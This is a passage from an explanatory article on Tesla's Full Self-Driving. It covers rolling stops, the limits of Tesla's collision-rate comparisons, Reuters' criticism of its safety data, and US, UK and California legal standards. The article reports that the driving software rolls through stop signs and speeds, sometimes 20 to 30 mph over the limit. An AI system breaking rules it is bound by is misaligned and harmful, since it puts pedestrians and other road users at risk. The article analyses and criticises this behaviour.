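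The time saved also grows with the fleet. If a rolling stop saves two seconds, a million of them save about 556 hours, and in this example the cars fail to detect one person. Whether the time saved justifies the risk depends on how often an undetected person is injured, which nobody knows. The people in the car get the extra time, but much of the risk falls on people outside it.

### The law as a proxy for safety

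The law requires drivers to stop so that they will look properly and give way. Stopping is a proxy for this, because a police officer can see whether the wheels stopped much more easily than whether the driver was paying attention. A car can obey the rule and still pull out in front of a vehicle hidden by a hedge.

Obeying a traffic rule is sometimes more dangerous than breaking it. A car that stays on its side of a double yellow line may pass too close to a cyclist. One that does not cross a stop line may block an ambulance behind it. Developers therefore need to allow some exceptions, but it is difficult to do so without also allowing every common driving habit.

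*Tesla Rolling Stops* distinguishes driving around a disabled vehicle, which the car must do to continue, from rolling through a stop sign, which saves a few seconds. Waymo's exception for conflicting laws is narrower and may not cover driving around the disabled vehicle. Neither test permits an ordinary rolling stop, because the car can stop fully without endangering anyone or blocking the road for more than a moment.

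The risks favor following the law by default, because a mistaken rolling stop can injure someone, while a needless full stop usually delays the car by a couple of seconds. Speeding is a harder case, because keeping to the limit in faster traffic has its own risks.

### Tesla's collision rates

Tesla defends FSD more broadly by saying that cars using it crash less often than cars driven by people. If that is true, objecting to a few broken traffic rules could seem unreasonable.

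Tesla makes the best version of the claim in its evidence for European approval, which compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The rates below are for North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one that deployed an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset.

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
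|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access (mostly residential) | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

The FSD rates come from 382 major collisions in about 1.9 billion miles, and chance is very unlikely to explain the differences. Separating the types of road matters because customers drove 63 percent of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46 percent of their manual miles. If Tesla had combined all roads, FSD's rate would have been 61 percent lower than the manual rate. Applying the FSD rates to the mix of roads in manual driving reduces the difference to 48 percent.

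Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may switch it off when driving becomes difficult. Tesla therefore describes its results as "observational associations" rather than estimates of what FSD caused.

An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose difficult miles have six times the crash rate of easy ones, whether a person or FSD is driving, and make up 20 percent of manual miles but only 5 percent of FSD miles. FSD's overall crash rate would then be 37.5 percent lower than the manual rate, even though the software made no difference. This is close to the 40 percent that Tesla found on local roads. Nobody has published the real shares of difficult miles, so selection may explain much less of Tesla's difference than in this example, or more.

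The cars may differ as well. Tesla limited the FSD group to vehicles with its newer HW4 computer but does not describe a matching limit for the manual group.

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it. The federal crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds, so it would include a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds earlier, while Tesla's count would not. The shorter window probably cannot explain the whole difference between FSD's collision rate and the manual rate. On local roads, FSD would have needed about 33 major collisions beyond the 49 Tesla counted to match the manual rate.

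The monthly figures are less stable. In October 2025, the only month of the fourth quarter in the data, FSD had 15 major collisions on local roads, or 1.16 per million miles, compared with 1.03 for manual driving. Tesla released version 14 that month. But the confidence interval for FSD's rate runs from 0.65 to 1.91, and FSD had only one major collision on arterial roads, so the month is not good evidence that the software got worse.

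### Criticism and replies

Reuters examined a different comparison, the one in Tesla's public safety report. Tesla compared its cars with all American vehicles and at first claimed that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called it misleading marketing.

The largest error was in the definition of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's advantage fell from about ten times to about three. He did not accept even the lower figure as a measure of FSD's safety, because the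 method had other flaws.

One difference was the age of the cars. The average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle was 12.8, and newer cars of most brands have more features that prevent crashes. Koopman likened the comparison to boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber. In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot, which drivers use mostly on highways, from the calculation and reduced its claim to about seven times, but it still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

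The comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids the mismatch and much of the age problem. But both sets of figures are still affected by drivers choosing when to use FSD, and both measure the driver and the software together. If FSD misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the avoided collision counts in the software's favor.

Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions. Kirkham and Mannes reported in *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* that Tesla had sent the Dutch regulator, RDW, a link to its safety report in 2024 and had shown Swedish officials the seven-times claim in April 2026. RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics, and the Swedish Transport Agency said it looked beyond headline figures.

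The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that the figures were open to question but told parliament that they had played no part in RDW's positive assessment. He refused to reopen the approval, Gore-Langton reported in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. The agency had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also done its own tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

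These replies are compatible, since Tesla gave RDW much more than the public safety report. Tesla says it spent several months checking the North American collision data with RDW, including whether FSD was on in each case and whether any collisions appeared twice. Such an audit can confirm that Tesla counted correctly, but it cannot correct for drivers' choices about when to use the system. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council wanted Tesla to give the data to a university for independent verification.

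According to Reuters, Tesla reported three highway collisions and nine on other roads for cars with FSD in five European countries between April and August 2026, compared with 137 and 490 for manually driven cars. Without the distance each group drove, these counts don't show which group had the lower collision rate.

Tesla's robotaxis have a much worse record than its supervised cars. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, by Tesla's own metrics, human drivers were four times safer than the robotaxis. The robotaxi fleet is small, and its crashes include one at 2 mph that many private drivers might never have reported, although it sent someone to the hospital. The contrast still gives some reason to think that drivers' supervision and their choice of where to use FSD contribute to the lower crash rates in customers' cars.

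### Why fewer crashes would not make a habit safe

Even if FSD halves the number of crashes, some of its habits may still be unsafe. Suppose manual driving causes 100 crashes over some distance, two of them from rolling stops, and FSD causes 50 over the same distance, four from rolling stops. FSD is much safer overall, but its rolling stops cause twice as many crashes. If full stops would prevent those four crashes, the relevant choice is between FSD with 50 crashes and FSD with 46.

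To test whether a driving habit is safe, a developer would have to compare the same software with and without the habit on similar roads. Former labelers told Reuters that FSD clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers treated the problem as a low priority. One recalled cars exceeding the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced its Mad Max mode. A falling collision rate would not show whether that speeding was safe, because other improvements could hide its effects.

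Tesla's measure is also badly suited to detecting harm from rolling stops. Besides major collisions, Tesla counts minor ones, in which the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A car of mass M that hits a person of mass m at speed v and carries them along loses

v × m / (M + m)

An 1,800-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram person at 9 km/h (5.6 mph) loses about 0.4 km/h of speed. The collision could seriously injure the person and still not count as even a minor collision. At 48 km/h (30 mph), the car still loses only about 1.9 km/h. Tesla's collision rates are therefore a poor measure of harm to pedestrians, who are among the people a rolling stop puts at risk.

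### Three legal standards

Regulators in the United States and Britain judge lawbreaking by automated cars differently. NHTSA's defect test is based on risk, so breaking traffic laws counts as evidence against a design but does not automatically make it defective. NHTSA still uses this test, which covers supervised systems such as FSD. In May 2026, the agency had four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot, according to Reuters. NHTSA referred questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action.

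Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for cars that drive themselves without supervision. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than average driving, so copying what most people do is not enough. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, which allows an occasional error but hardly a policy of rolling past stop signs. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in 2025 the government planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. FSD (Supervised) falls outside this standard because its driver has to watch the road.

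California's DMV told NBC News in 2022 that it expected all vehicles to comply with traffic law, but police had nobody to ticket when a car had no driver. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance for an individual violation from July 1, 2026, without having to show that the violation made a crash likely. The notice is not an ordinary ticket with a fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the DMV, which controls the permits that driverless cars need.

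The consequences of a single rolling stop at an empty intersection would therefore depend on the type of car and the regulator. In California, the manufacturer of a driverless car could receive a notice, while NHTSA would be more interested in whether the software did the same thing across the fleet. If the car was a Tesla on FSD with a person at the wheel, the California notice would not apply, and the police could ticket the driver. The same is true of Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which according to Reuters operates under a permit that requires a human driver.

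That leaves the driver legally responsible for a decision Tesla's software made. Koopman told Streetsblog that neither federal nor state law was designed to assign liability when a person and a computer share the driving. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman (2023) rejected the industry's view that existing law is sufficient and called for new legal approaches. Mercedes has gone further than Tesla. Ingram and Kolodny reported that the company said it was willing to accept liability for accidents in situations where it had promised its Drive Pilot system would be safe and obey traffic laws.
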